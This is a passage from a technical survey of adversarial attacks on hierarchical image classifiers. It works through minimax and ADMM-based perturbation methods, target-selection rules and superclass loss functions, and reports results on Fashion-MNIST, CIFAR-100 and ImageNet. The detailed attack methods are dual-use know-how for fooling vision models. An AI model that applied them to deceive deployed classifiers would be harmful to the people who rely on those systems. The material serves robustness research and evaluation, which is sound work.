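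Alkhouri and colleagues define the smallest perturbations for three of the goals: changing the label, leaving the superclass and reaching a given label. For moving from one superclass to another, they use an average instead. They compute the mean size of the smallest perturbation that takes pictures of label $m$ to label $n$, then average these means over all pairs with $m$ in the first superclass and $n$ in the second. They use the result to look for groupings in which moving between superclasses is harder than moving within one, and an average is reasonable for that purpose.

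The distance an attacker must cover to enter a superclass is the distance to its nearest label, not the average over its labels, because the attacker can choose which label to target. For the Persian in the example, the average over sedan and truck is 2.75, while the nearest label is at 2.5. The gap can be much larger. If a superclass has one label at distance 1 and nine at distance 5, the average is 4.6, but the attacker only has to cover a distance of 1.

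Averaging over pictures before choosing a label causes a subtler error. Suppose one cat picture needs a change of 1 to become a sedan and 3 to become a truck, while another needs 3 to become a sedan and 1 to become a truck. Both labels need an average change of 2, but an attacker who picks the label separately for each picture needs a change of only 1 each time. A correct measurement takes the smallest change across labels for each picture, then averages over pictures.

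### Three uses of the word "targeted"

In most work on adversarial examples, a targeted attack has to produce one label the attacker chose. *Adversarial Examples* illustrates this with face recognition, where a targeted attacker tries to pass as a particular authorised person, while an untargeted one only tries to avoid being recognised.

The target can also be a chosen superclass. Brunner and colleagues carried out such an attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose full list of labels they didn't know. They wanted the service to label a photograph of a person as a bear, and they accepted any top label that contained the word "bear", including "grizzly bear" and "brown bear". If they had accepted only "bear", the search could have got stuck whenever another bear label ranked first. After 346 queries, the service returned "Bear", "Carnivore" and "Grizzly Bear" for the altered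 photograph, although the change was still visible.

The attack had to meet a stricter condition than entering a superclass, because the service returns several labels at once. It had to put a bear label at the top of the list and keep "face", "facial expression", "skin" and "person" out of the list entirely. A second test only required pedestrians to disappear from a street scene, with no particular replacement. This is a strict version of leaving a superclass, and it took 1,000 queries. The transfer attack by Inkawhich and colleagues that accepted either of two dog classes also had a chosen superclass.

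In the third use, an algorithm picks the target label only to move the prediction out of the true superclass. Ma and colleagues call their method a worst-case targeted attack. It runs PGD towards one label outside that superclass, tries another if that fails, and stops at the first success. Each run has a target, but the attack as a whole doesn't, since a cat misclassified as a sedan counts the same as one misclassified as a stop sign.

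Some privacy tools work in a similar way, altering a person's photographs so that software can't infer something sensitive from them. *Exploiting vulnerabilities of deep neural networks for privacy protection* (2020) describes one that draws its target label at random, which makes the change harder to undo. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) gives the selection rule of a closely related method. The rule sorts the labels by probability, skips the most probable ones until their total passes a threshold, and picks at random from the remaining labels for non-private scenes. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 and a threshold of 0.8, only the last two labels can become the target, and the photograph's owner doesn't care which one does.

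Phrases such as "targeting superclasses" add to the confusion. Dong and colleagues use that phrase for attacks on the picture's own superclass, such as "equine" for a horse. Their search raises the loss for the correct answer without steering the prediction toward a chosen superclass.

Most published superclass attacks are untargeted, meaning that the attacker doesn't choose which superclass the image should enter. Examples include the attacks by Ma and colleagues, Kumano and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and Shamsabadi and colleagues. Shamsabadi and colleagues sort the ImageNet labels into 11 groups and accept any label outside the original group. They prefer untargeted attacks because targeted ones generally need larger distortions and more time. One attack in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* comes closer to being targeted. It makes the true label compete only with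 labels at or beyond a set distance in the tree, so the attacker sets a minimum distance for the error but doesn't choose the wrong answer itself.

Results for leaving a superclass are therefore weak evidence about entering a chosen one. If an attack finds nearly every perturbation that exists, its success rate for leaving is an upper limit on the success rate for entering any one superclass. Counting how many images end up in each superclass doesn't measure the rate for entering it, because an untargeted attack usually stops at the first label it reaches outside the original superclass. In the five-label example, an ideal untargeted attack always ends at the stop sign, even though a targeted attack with a budget slightly above 2.5 could reach a vehicle.

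### When the goals coincide

If the true superclass has only one label, leaving it is the same as changing the label. Kumano and colleagues note that their definition then reduces to that of an ordinary adversarial example. Likewise, if the chosen superclass has only one label, entering it is the same as reaching that label. In the example, the signs superclass contains only the stop sign, so entering the superclass and reaching the stop sign label both require a perturbation of size 1.8.

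Superclasses with a single label are common. In the Fashion-MNIST grouping, trousers, dresses and bags each form their own superclass. The ImageNet grouping used by Kumano and colleagues sorts 1,000 labels into 558 superclasses. At least 116 of these must have a single label, because if fewer did, and the rest had at least two each, the total would exceed 1,000. For pictures in single-label superclasses, a superclass attack is the same as a flat attack, so an average over the whole dataset mixes these results with those for superclasses that have several labels.

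When a grouping has only two superclasses, a picture that leaves one has to enter the other, so an untargeted superclass attack is also a targeted one. Shamsabadi and colleagues mention a set of scenes with 60 private labels and 305 non-private ones. Leaving "private" there means entering "non-private", although the attacker still has 305 labels to choose from. CIFAR-10 also has two superclasses, animals and vehicles, so the attacks on it that Ma and colleagues present as attacks on the true superclass are also evidence about entering a chosen one. Their CIFAR-100 attacks are not such evidence, because a picture that leaves its superclass there can land in any of 19 others.

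### Overlapping superclasses

The ordering of the attacks by difficulty relies on each label having one superclass. Kumano and colleagues explicitly assume this, and the trees in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* don't allow a label to have two parents. Ma and colleagues say their notation also covers overlapping superclasses, but their definition of success refers to a single true superclass.

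When superclasses overlap, it becomes unclear what counts as leaving one. A houseboat could belong to both "vehicle" and "home". If an attack changes the predicted class from houseboat to sedan, the image has left "home" but not "vehicle". A definition of success has to specify whether the image must leave one named superclass, at least one, or all of them. Leaving at least one is never harder than leaving a named one, which is never harder than leaving them all.

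When superclasses overlap, the score condition for entering one stays the same, but entering may require a smaller perturbation than leaving. If the five-label example also has a superclass called "Thai breeds", and Siamese belongs to both it and cats, then a perturbation of size 1 can move the picture of the Persian into "Thai breeds" while it is still classified as a cat. Leaving cats still requires 1.8. The proof fails because entering $c$ no longer implies leaving $a$. Changing the label still requires no larger a perturbation than entering a superclass that doesn't contain $y$, and entering a superclass still requires no larger a perturbation than reaching a given label inside it. If $y$ already belongs to the chosen superclass, no perturbation is needed to enter it.

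Leino and Fredrikson list which labels may share a group, and they allow groups to overlap. They count a picture as robust if its top label, or its set of top few labels, fits inside one group and stays the same under every allowed perturbation. For example, one group might hold "highway" and "pasture", which can appear in the same satellite picture, and another might hold "pasture" and "forest". Confusing the labels within either pair is then acceptable, but confusing "highway" with "forest" is not, even though both share a group with "pasture". Merging the two groups into one superclass would lose that distinction.

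For groups that don't overlap, the definition is stricter than requiring the top label to stay in its superclass. Suppose the classifier ranks "Persian cat" first and a dog label second for the original picture, and a perturbation moves "Siamese cat" to first while the dog label stays second. The top label is still a cat, but the picture fails the test because the top label has changed and the top two include a dog.

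Dong and colleagues train with up to five trees that share the same labels but group them into different superclasses, with no overlap between superclasses in the same tree. They add up the losses from all the trees. Each tree has its own map $T$, so the ordering of costs holds within every tree, but a perturbation that moves an image out of its superclass in one tree may leave it in its superclass in another.

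## Finding the smallest perturbation that changes the superclass

The smallest perturbations in the five-label example can be worked out by hand, but a neural network's scores are too complicated for that, so the attacker needs a search method. *A Minimax Approach to Perturbation Attacks on Hierarchical Image Classifiers* (Alkhouri, Matloub and colleagues, 2020) uses existing targeted attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, to push pictures towards labels outside their true superclass. *Fooling the Big Picture in Classification Tasks* (Alkhouri, Atia and Mikhael, 2022) replaces these attacks with an optimisation problem written for bottom-up classifiers. Solving it requires only the scores, their gradients and the superclass map.

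The newer formulation also puts a weaker constraint on the perturbation than an ordinary targeted attack does, because the chosen label only has to score higher than the labels in the true superclass.

### The minimax constraint

Let $a$ be the true superclass and $D(\delta)$ the size of the perturbation, for example its squared $\ell_2$ norm. With the signs set so that the largest score wins, the attacker solves

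$$\min_\delta\; D(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{j\notin S_a}\;\max_{l\in S_a}\;\big[g_l(x+\delta)-g_j(x+\delta)\big]<0$$

The bracket is the lead that label $l$, in the true superclass, has over an outside label $j$. The inner maximum is the largest lead that any label in the superclass has over $j$, and the outer minimum is the smallest such lead across all outside labels. Once the result drops below zero, some outside label scores higher than every label in the superclass. Alkhouri and colleagues compare this to a game in which one player picks the outside label and the other picks the strongest superclass label to defend against it.

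In the five-label example, Persian starts 2.5 ahead of truck, 3.6 ahead of stop sign and 4 ahead of sedan, so the expression starts at 2.5. If the attacker lowers $x_2$ to −2, stop sign scores 0.4 and Persian scores 0. The expression is then −0.4, and the classifier no longer labels the picture as a cat.

The outer minimum makes the problem hard. Each outside label has its own region of successful perturbations, and the constraint accepts a point in any of them, so a search heading for one region can miss a closer one. The solution is to give each outside label $j$ a problem of its own:

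$$\min_\delta\; D(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_j(x+\delta)>g_l(x+\delta)\ \text{ for every } l\in S_a$$

The attacker solves all of these problems and keeps the smallest perturbation. This gives the same answer as the original problem, because the smallest perturbation that moves an image out of its superclass moves it to the nearest label outside that superclass.

### Linear estimates and a safety margin

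The scores in each of these problems are still complicated functions of the pixels. Alkhouri and colleagues replace them with first-order estimates, $g_i(x+\delta)\approx g_i(x)+\delta^\top\nabla_x g_i(x)$, computed once at the original picture. The condition for label $j$ then becomes

$$\delta^\top\big(\nabla_x g_j(x)-\nabla_x g_l(x)\big)\;\ge\; g_l(x)-g_j(x)+\kappa\quad\text{for every } l\in S_a$$

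The left side estimates how much $j$ gains on $l$. The right side is how far $j$ starts behind, plus a safety margin $\kappa$.

Each of these conditions allows only the perturbations on one side of a flat boundary. The region that satisfies all of them is therefore convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Finding the point in this region with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm is a convex program, so any local minimum a solver finds is also the global minimum. Alkhouri and colleagues also require every altered pixel value to stay between 0 and 1. These limits are flat boundaries too, so the program remains convex.

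If the true superclass has only one label and no pixel reaches its limit, the program has an exact answer:

$$\delta=\frac{g_l(x)-g_j(x)+\kappa}{\|v\|_2^2}\,v,\qquad v=\nabla_x g_j(x)-\nabla_x g_l(x)$$

The perturbation points in the direction that raises the score of $j$ fastest relative to that of $l$, and its size is the gap plus the margin, divided by $\|v\|_2$. When the superclass contains several labels, the smallest perturbation may have to satisfy two or more conditions with equality, and finding it requires a solver.

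The margin $\kappa$ ensures that a smallest perturbation exists, since without it the attacker could always move closer to a tie. It also leaves room for error in the linear estimates. In theory $\kappa$ can be tiny, but Alkhouri and colleagues set it to 10 logits in their main experiment. If the estimates were exact, the new label would be about 22,000 times as probable as any label in the true superclass. Such a perturbation is well past the boundary, so it isn't the smallest one that changes the superclass.

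### Solving the program with ADMM

Any general solver for convex programs can then find the perturbation. Alkhouri and colleagues also wrote their own solver using the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which updates one group of variables at a time while holding the others fixed. For a given candidate $j$, they write the conditions on the perturbation $\delta$ as $G^\top\delta\le b$. Each label $l$ in the true superclass contributes a column $\nabla_x g_l-\nabla_x g_j$ to the matrix $G$ and an entry $g_j(x)-g_l(x)-\kappa$ to the vector $b$.

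A slack variable $z\ge 0$ turns the inequality into an equation, $G^\top\delta+z=b$. It records how much room each condition has to spare. In the five-label example with no margin, the smallest move to truck makes truck tie with Persian but leaves it 1 ahead of Siamese, so the slacks are 0 and 1. A further vector $\mu$ keeps a running total of how far the equation is from holding. Starting from zero, the solver repeats three steps:

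$$\delta\leftarrow r\,(2I+r\,GG^\top)^{-1}G\,(b-z-\mu)$$

$$z\leftarrow\max(0,\;b-G^\top\delta-\mu)$$

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+G^\top\delta+z-b$$

The first step finds the best compromise between a small perturbation and satisfying the equation, with $r$ setting the weight on the equation. The second adjusts the slack, and the third increases the pressure on any condition that $\delta$ still breaks. (In the second step, the 2022 paper prints $G^\top\delta-b$ where the derivation requires $b-G^\top\delta$, probably by mistake.)

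In the stop sign example, only the condition against Persian matters. With $r=1$ and no margin, the solver's first four perturbations have sizes 1.2, 1.6, 1.73 and 1.78, approaching the true minimum of 1.8 from below. Stopping early therefore gives a perturbation slightly too small to satisfy the condition.

The matrix in the first step has a row and a column for every pixel value. That is manageable for a 28 by 28 picture, which has 784 values, but a standard ImageNet input has 150,528, so the matrix would have more than 22 billion entries. We can avoid forming this matrix by using a well-known identity to rewrite $(2I+rGG^\top)^{-1}G$ as $G(2I+rG^\top G)^{-1}$. If the solver handles the pixel limits separately, the matrix to invert has only one row per label in the true superclass.

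### The targeted version

The published attack accepts any label outside the true superclass. To enter a chosen superclass $c$ instead, the attacker changes both label sets. The candidates are now the labels in $c$, and each has to beat every label outside $c$:

$$\min_\delta\; D(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{j\in S_c}\;\max_{i\notin S_c}\;\big[g_i(x+\delta)-g_j(x+\delta)\big]<0$$

The rest of the method is unchanged. The attacker solves one problem for each label in $c$, using the same linear estimation and solver, and keeps the smallest perturbation.

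Changing only the candidate classes can make the attack miss its target superclass. Suppose the attacker wants a T-shirt in Fashion-MNIST to be classified as a shoe, and requires "sandal" to score higher than only the four kinds of top. The perturbation could raise "bag" above "sandal", and the classifier would then put the image in "other".

The two goals require different numbers of programs and constraints. To leave "top" in Fashion-MNIST, the attack tries each of the six labels outside it, and each must score higher than all four tops. To enter "shoes", it tries sandal, sneaker and ankle boot, and each must score higher than all seven labels that aren't shoes. The table omits the limits on pixel values, which are the same for both goals.

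| Goal | Programs to solve | Constraints in each | Total constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave "top" in Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Enter "shoes" in Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| Leave a superclass in CIFAR-100 | 95 | 5 | 475 |
| Enter a superclass in CIFAR-100 | 5 | 95 | 475 |

Entering a small superclass can therefore take less computation than leaving one, even though it never takes a smaller perturbation. Either attack requires the gradient of every label if the attacker tries all candidates. In the targeted attack, many of the constraints will be irrelevant because most labels score far below the highest. The attacker could begin with the constraints for the few highest-scoring rivals and add another rival's constraint only if that rival gets the highest score on the altered image.

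### Shortcuts for choosing the label

Trying every label outside the image's superclass is slow when there are hundreds, so Alkhouri and colleagues propose faster methods for changing the superclass. The simplest picks the outside label with the highest score on the original image and solves the optimization problem for that label only.

A more careful version first runs an ordinary flat attack. If this changes the superclass with a small enough perturbation, the search ends. Otherwise, the attacker solves the programs for the few highest-scoring labels outside the superclass, one after another, and stops at the first perturbation below a set size. If none is small enough, the attacker keeps the smallest.

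The remaining shortcut also takes the few highest-scoring labels but puts all their constraints into one program, so every one of these labels must outscore the whole true superclass at the same time. This is needlessly strict, since only one of them needs to. In the formula, it replaces the outer minimum with a maximum. The extra constraints can only shrink the region of allowed perturbations, so the perturbation it finds is never smaller than the one for the highest-scoring label alone, as Alkhouri and colleagues prove.

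In the five-label example, the combined program has no solution. The two highest-scoring labels outside "cats" are truck and stop sign, but truck beats Persian only if $x_2$ is above 2.5, and stop sign beats it only if $x_2$ is below −1.8. A targeted attacker could make both vehicles beat every other label, but this would require $x_1=3$ and $x_2=4.5$, a perturbation of size 5.4, compared with 2.5 for truck alone.

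### Choosing by distance instead of score

The highest-scoring label isn't always the nearest. In the five-label example, the simplest shortcut selects truck, which requires a perturbation of size 2.5, although stop sign requires only 1.8.

The formula for a single rival suggests a better rule, which is to divide each label's gap by the length of the gradient difference and pick the smallest result:

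$$\frac{g_y(x)-g_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x g_y(x)-\nabla_x g_j(x)\|_2}$$

Here $y$ is the current top label. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) proves that for a linear classifier this rule finds the label that needs the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation. The paper describes the gap as a distance and the gradient difference as the speed at which the attack covers it.

| Label | Gap to Persian | Gap divided by gradient difference | True cost of reaching it |
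|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stop sign | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Sedan | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The rule correctly picks stop sign for leaving "cats". For entering "vehicles", it picks sedan, which needs a perturbation of size 3, over truck, which needs only 2.5. It estimates 2 for sedan because the estimate is based only on Persian, but the same perturbation also raises the score for Siamese. This problem hardly arises in flat attacks, where overtaking the top label is enough, but a superclass attacker has to overtake several labels.

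The corrected rule computes the ratio against every label that the candidate has to beat and takes the largest. The ratio for sedan against Siamese is 3, so the rule gives 3 for sedan and 2.5 for truck, and picks truck. Under the linear estimates, this number is a lower limit on the size of the perturbation the candidate needs, because satisfying all the constraints takes at least as large a perturbation as satisfying the hardest one. An attacker can therefore solve the programs in order of their lower limits and stop once a solution is smaller than every remaining limit. Solving for truck gives a perturbation of size 2.5, and sedan needs at least 3, so the attacker doesn't have to solve the program for sedan.

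MALT applies the simple ratio to neural networks. It computes the ratio for the 100 labels with the highest logits, then targets the nine with the smallest ratios using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Melamed and colleagues compared this with AutoAttack, whose targeted attacks target the nine labels with the highest logits, on four CIFAR-100 and five ImageNet networks built to resist attacks. MALT fooled the networks on every picture that AutoAttack did, plus a few more. In two of the extra cases, the labels that worked had the 18th and 52nd highest logits.

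MALT lowered accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points more than AutoAttack on any network. It ran about five times as fast on ImageNet, but mostly because it uses one kind of attack where AutoAttack uses four. One of those four accounts for 5,000 of AutoAttack's 9,727 passes through the network, while MALT needs 1,900 in total. MALT also counts any wrong label as a success, so its results don't show how much the ratio would help a superclass attacker.

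Alkhouri and colleagues had already used a ratio of this kind in 2022, but only in a flat attack that served as a comparison. That attack limited the largest change to any single input value, so it divided the gap by the sum of the absolute gradient differences. They chose labels for their own superclass attack by score alone.

An attacker can also put off choosing a target. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* describes how *DeepFool*, an older attack that ignores the class hierarchy, approximates the boundaries as linear, takes the shortest step across, and repeats the calculation from the new point. The target can therefore change along the way. The same choice arises in black-box attacks. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) contrasts losses that only lower the true label's probability, which let the search drift among wrong labels, with a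 margin loss that follows whichever wrong label currently has the highest logit. The margin loss in effect reapplies the highest-score rule at every step, so it can still favour a truck over a closer stop sign.

### Results on Fashion-MNIST

Alkhouri and colleagues tested their attack on a small network with two convolutional layers and about 62,000 weights. The network gave the right label for 90.09% of the 10,000 test pictures and the right superclass for 97.27%.

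To check the shortcuts, they first solved the program for every outside label on 1,000 pictures. The highest-scoring outside label gave the smallest perturbation in 788 cases. In another 176, the best label was among the next few highest, and in 36 it was further down. The highest-score rule therefore missed the best label about a fifth of the time. But these pictures have only six to nine outside labels, so a shortlist of three covers at least a third of the labels. On ImageNet, three labels would be a tiny fraction of the choices, and MALT's successes at ranks 18 and 52 suggest that the shortlist would often omit the best one.

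The next table compares the four methods, all using the basic ADMM solver with ten iterations. Perturbation size is the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation as a percentage of the image's norm, averaged over 1,000 images. The loss is the share of the original superclass accuracy that the attack removed.

| Method | Loss of superclass accuracy | Perturbation size | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every outside label | 96.19% | 16.08% | 427 seconds |
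| Flat attack first, then the top three one by one | 95.58% | 12.99% | 71 seconds |
| Highest-scoring outside label only | 90.13% | 15.99% | 69 seconds |
| Top three at once | 90.13% | 24.89% | 73 seconds |

Requiring three labels to win at once made the perturbations more than 50% larger than using the highest-scoring label alone, with no more success. The second method produced smaller perturbations than trying every label because it begins with a flat attack. When that attack changed the superclass, its small perturbation counted towards the average. The method that tried every label did not include a flat attack.

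The main comparison was with two flat attacks, MI-FGSM and a form of PGD whose $\ell_2$ budget grew with each iteration. MI-FGSM takes gradient steps with momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of the earlier ones.

| Attack | Superclass accuracy afterwards | Loss of superclass accuracy | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, aimed at labels | 56.47% | 41.95% | 6.43% |
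| PGD, aimed at labels | 59.91% | 40.1% | 7.23% |
| 2022 superclass attack, flat attack first | 4.08% | 95.81% | 13.09% |
| 2020 superclass attack | 0.29% | 99.7% | 18.11% |

The PGD figure of 40.1% seems to be 100% minus the remaining accuracy. The loss is 38.4% if calculated like the others, as a share of the original 97.27% accuracy.

The flat attacks changed the label of almost every picture, leaving label accuracies of 0% and 0.11%. More than half the time, the new label was in the same superclass. For example, MI-FGSM changed the label of one picture from "pullover" to "shirt". On the same picture, the 2022 attack changed the superclass from "top" to "other". The 2022 attack used perturbations about 28% smaller than the 2020 attack did, but left slightly more superclass predictions correct.

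The success rates of individual methods are less certain than their decimal places imply. Alkhouri and colleagues report that, on the full test set, the highest-scoring-label method failed to change the superclass for 194 of 10,000 pictures, or about 2%. The 90.13% loss in the 1,000-picture test would leave the superclass correct nearly 10% of the time.

### Whether the flat attacks had a fair chance

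The superclass attack used perturbations about twice as large as those of the flat attacks, so the gap between 95.81% and 41.95% doesn't come from the choice of goal alone. MI-FGSM could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.3 would give a perturbation of at least 30% of the picture's norm, but the average was 6.43%. The attack probably stopped once the label changed. With twice the perturbation, it might have moved images out of their superclass more often, or it might only have made the classifier more confident that the pullover was a shirt.

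A second experiment gives a fairer comparison. Alkhouri and colleagues attacked a signal detector that identifies which of 15 known sequences, grouped into four superclasses, passed through an unknown filter. The superclass attack removed 99.07% of the superclass accuracy with an average perturbation of 12.32%, while a one-step flat attack removed 54.79% with 13.46%. Targeting the superclass clearly helped, although a multi-step flat attack would have been a stronger baseline. The detector's scores also have a simple mathematical form, so the result may not carry over to image networks.

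For images, the fair test is to plot superclass accuracy against perturbation size for both kinds of attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue for such curves for flat attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers*, because the ranking of defences can depend on the budget. When they moved away from the usual $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences shifted by at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking.

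### How far the perturbations are from the smallest

Any perturbation that changes the superclass gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest one. Alkhouri and colleagues prove that trying every label outside the original superclass gives the exact minimum, but the proof assumes that the attacker finds the smallest perturbation for each label using the classifier's true scores. If the attacker uses linear estimates instead, a perturbation may be larger than necessary or fail to change the superclass. The algorithm checks each perturbation on the real classifier and discards those that don't change the superclass.

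Comparing solvers gives an idea of how much larger than necessary the perturbations were. Alkhouri and colleagues ran the highest-scoring-label method with three solvers. A general-purpose solver run to a tight tolerance produced perturbations with an average size of 18.77%. Ten iterations of ADMM reduced the average to 15.99%, and a version of ADMM that tested the real classifier after each iteration and could stop early reduced it to 12.52%. All three removed between 90% and 93% of the superclass accuracy.

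If the general-purpose solver found the smallest perturbation that met the constraints, the smaller perturbations from ADMM must have violated some of those constraints. They still fooled the network about as often, so the margin of 10 was far larger than necessary for many pictures. The 13.09% in the main comparison is therefore a loose upper limit on the perturbation needed to leave a superclass, and it exaggerates how much harder this is than changing a label.

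Recomputing the gradients would help too. After solving the program, the attacker can compute new linear estimates at the altered picture and solve again, still measuring the perturbation from the original. The margin can shrink as the estimates improve near the boundary. Tests by Melamed and colleagues suggest that this matters most for pictures that are hard to attack. On networks built to resist attacks, within the usual perturbation budgets, the gradient changed little in random directions but more in the directions an attack would take, because small deviations added up. Linear estimates of the logits still followed the real ones fairly closely. They seemed to do worse on a picture that AutoAttack had failed to alter successfully, and Melamed and colleagues suspect that networks are less linear around such pictures.

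Newer solvers for flat attacks already update their gradients as they run. To the existing solvers, Scionis and colleagues add a minimum-norm form of APGD that shrinks its search radius after each success and expands it after each failure. They run several such solvers on every image and keep the smallest perturbation found. Some runs target one of the nine wrong labels with the highest confidence, but any wrong label counts as a success. To find the smallest perturbation that leaves a superclass, one would count only labels outside it as successes and draw the nine targets from those labels. For an attack that enters a chosen superclass, both the targets and the accepted labels would have to come from that superclass.

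Fashion-MNIST is also an easy test for this method. Its pictures are small and greyscale, there are only ten labels, and the network had no defence against attacks. Adversarial training usually forces an attacker to make larger changes, and estimates computed at the original picture tend to be less accurate for larger changes. But adversarial training can also make a network's scores more nearly linear, so the estimates might be more accurate than the size of the changes alone would suggest.

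## Attacking a superclass within a fixed budget

Researchers who test a classifier's robustness usually only need to know whether any perturbation within a fixed budget $\epsilon$ succeeds, not the exact size of the smallest harmful one. An image can enter a chosen superclass $c$ within the budget when $d_{\text{enter}}(c)$ is below $\epsilon$. Checking this takes less computation than finding the smallest perturbation, because the attacker can stop at the first success without then shrinking the perturbation.

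Researchers usually report the superclass accuracy that remains after the attack. A better attack might have lowered it further, so this accuracy is an upper limit on the network's real robustness. When two attacks with the same budget give different accuracies on the same images, the lower one is closer to the real robustness.

### One target label at a time

The worst-case targeted attack of Ma and colleagues repeats ordinary PGD with a new target label each time. For a picture $x$ in superclass $a$, it works as follows:

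1. List every label outside $S_a$.
2. Take a label $t$ from the list, and start from $x$ plus random noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ in every pixel value.
3. Take a fixed number of PGD steps towards $t$.
4. If the classifier now predicts $t$, stop with a success. Otherwise remove $t$ from the list and return to step 2.
5. If the list is empty, stop with a failure.

"Worst case" means worst for the defender. The alternatives are to pick one target at random or to use only the target that needs the fewest steps.

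On the unprotected CIFAR-100 network, a 20-step flat PGD attack left 24.89% of pictures in the right superclass, and the worst-case attack left none. With adversarial training, the figures were 37.80% and 24.60%. Increasing the worst-case attack from 20 to 200 steps per target only reduced its figure to 24.00%. Because a resistant picture needs 95 runs, Ma and colleagues used 1,000 random test pictures for the worst-case attack. That gives a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points, much less than the gap between the two attacks.

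The choice of attack can also change which network looks safer. Ma and colleagues trained a second network on pictures pushed towards random labels outside their superclass. Under the flat attack, it kept 41.30% of pictures in the right superclass, compared with 37.80% for the network with ordinary adversarial training. Under the worst-case attack, it kept 22.10%, compared with 24.60% for the other network.

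To enter a chosen superclass $c$, the attacker replaces the list in step 1 with the labels in $S_c$, which cuts the maximum number of runs for CIFAR-100 from 95 to five. The published version checks only for the label $t$, and only after a run's last step. A run towards "sedan" may pass through "minivan", so an attacker who wants any vehicle should check after every step and accept every label in $S_c$.

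Cross-entropy isn't ideal for these runs either. Raising the probability of "sedan" also means lowering that of "minivan", which is unnecessary because both are in the chosen superclass. The attacker can avoid this by increasing $l_t - \max_{i \notin S_c} l_i$, which compares the target only with labels outside the superclass.

The attacker has good reason to try more than one label. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares targeted attacks across all pairs of source and target classes and finds that some targets need much larger perturbations than others.

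### Sorting the targets and stopping early

Kumano and colleagues made the worst-case attack faster by trying the labels outside the true superclass in order of their logits on the original image, highest first. They also tested versions that stop after the first $k$ targets. Their attacks end as soon as the predicted superclass is wrong, whichever label caused it.

The table gives the superclass accuracy of two adversarially trained networks after attacks that used cross-entropy loss and 100 steps per target. Before the attacks, accuracy was 76.5% on CIFAR-100 and 64.2% on a sample of 5,000 ImageNet images. For the unsorted attack, Kumano and colleagues tried labels in index order, since Ma and colleagues had not specified an order.

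| Targets tried | CIFAR-100 | Time | ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.2% | 1 minute | 27.5% | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 26.5% | 3 minutes | 24.0% | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 26.1% | 4 minutes | 22.5% | 6 minutes |
| 5 | 25.7% | 7 minutes | 21.9% | 9 minutes |
| All, sorted | 25.4% | 138 minutes | 20.6% | 1,530 minutes |
| All, unsorted | 25.4% | 170 minutes | 20.6% | 2,030 minutes |

Sorting the targets alone saved only 19% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 25% on ImageNet, because the attack still has to try every target on a picture that resists them all. About a quarter of the CIFAR-100 pictures resisted every target. Stopping early saved far more time. The last 90 targets took 131 of the 138 minutes but lowered the accuracy by only 0.3 points.

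Some of the gain from extra targets may come from extra random starts rather than the labels. Every run starts from new random noise, so an attack with five targets also has five random starts. Running PGD five times towards the same label would show how much the extra starts contribute.

An attacker targeting a CIFAR-100 superclass has only five labels to try, so has little need to stop early. The order in which labels are tried matters more in large superclasses. Shamsabadi and colleagues count 130 dog breeds among the ImageNet labels, and an attack on a superclass containing all of them would need up to 13,000 steps per picture at 100 steps per breed.

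An attacker can also order the targets by meaning. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) proposes choosing target labels by their similarity to the true label, as computed by language models and vision-language models. This order is the same for every network, which makes it easier to compare networks and explain the choice of targets. It is less useful to an attacker who can read a network's logits, since those reflect which labels that network confuses.

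### One run against the whole superclass

Kumano and colleagues also replaced the repeated runs with a single run whose loss covers every label in the true superclass. They tested 15 such losses. The most useful ones compare the labels in $S_a$ with $l_{\text{out}}$, the highest logit outside $S_a$. The attacker increases the loss at each step. In the weighted sum, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the probability of the label with logit $l_{\text{out}}$.

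| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum | $l_{\text{out}} - \max_{i \in S_a} l_i$ |
| Sum | $l_{\text{out}} - \sum_{i \in S_a} l_i$ |
| Weighted sum | $p_{\text{out}}\,l_{\text{out}} - \sum_{i \in S_a} p_i\,l_i$ |
| Log-sum-exp | $l_{\text{out}} - \ln \sum_{i \in S_a} \exp(l_i)$ |
| Summed cross-entropy | $-\sum_{i \in S_a} \ln p_i$ |

The maximum, the sum and the log-sum-exp differ in how much attention each label in the superclass gets. For the log-sum-exp, differentiating with respect to one logit gives

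$$w_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial l_i} \ln \sum_{j \in S_a} \exp(l_j) = \frac{\exp(l_i)}{\sum_{j \in S_a} \exp(l_j)}$$

By the chain rule, the input gradient of the log-sum-exp is $\sum_{i \in S_a} w_i \nabla_x l_i$. The weights $w_i$ are positive and add up to 1. Each $w_i$ is label $i$'s share of the superclass's total probability, because the softmax denominator cancels.

If the three cat labels have logits of 6, 5 and 2, the log-sum-exp gives them weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The maximum gives weights of 1, 0 and 0, so the attack ignores the second label even though its logit is close to the first. The plain sum gives each label a weight of 1, including the third, which has little chance of becoming the top prediction.

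### Why summed cross-entropy fails

Adding up the cross-entropy of every label in the superclass looks like a natural way to lower all of them, but it works badly. If the superclass has $n$ labels, the gradient of the summed loss with respect to the logit of a label $j$ in $S_a$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial l_j}\Big(-\sum_{i \in S_a} \ln p_i\Big) = n\,p_j - 1$$

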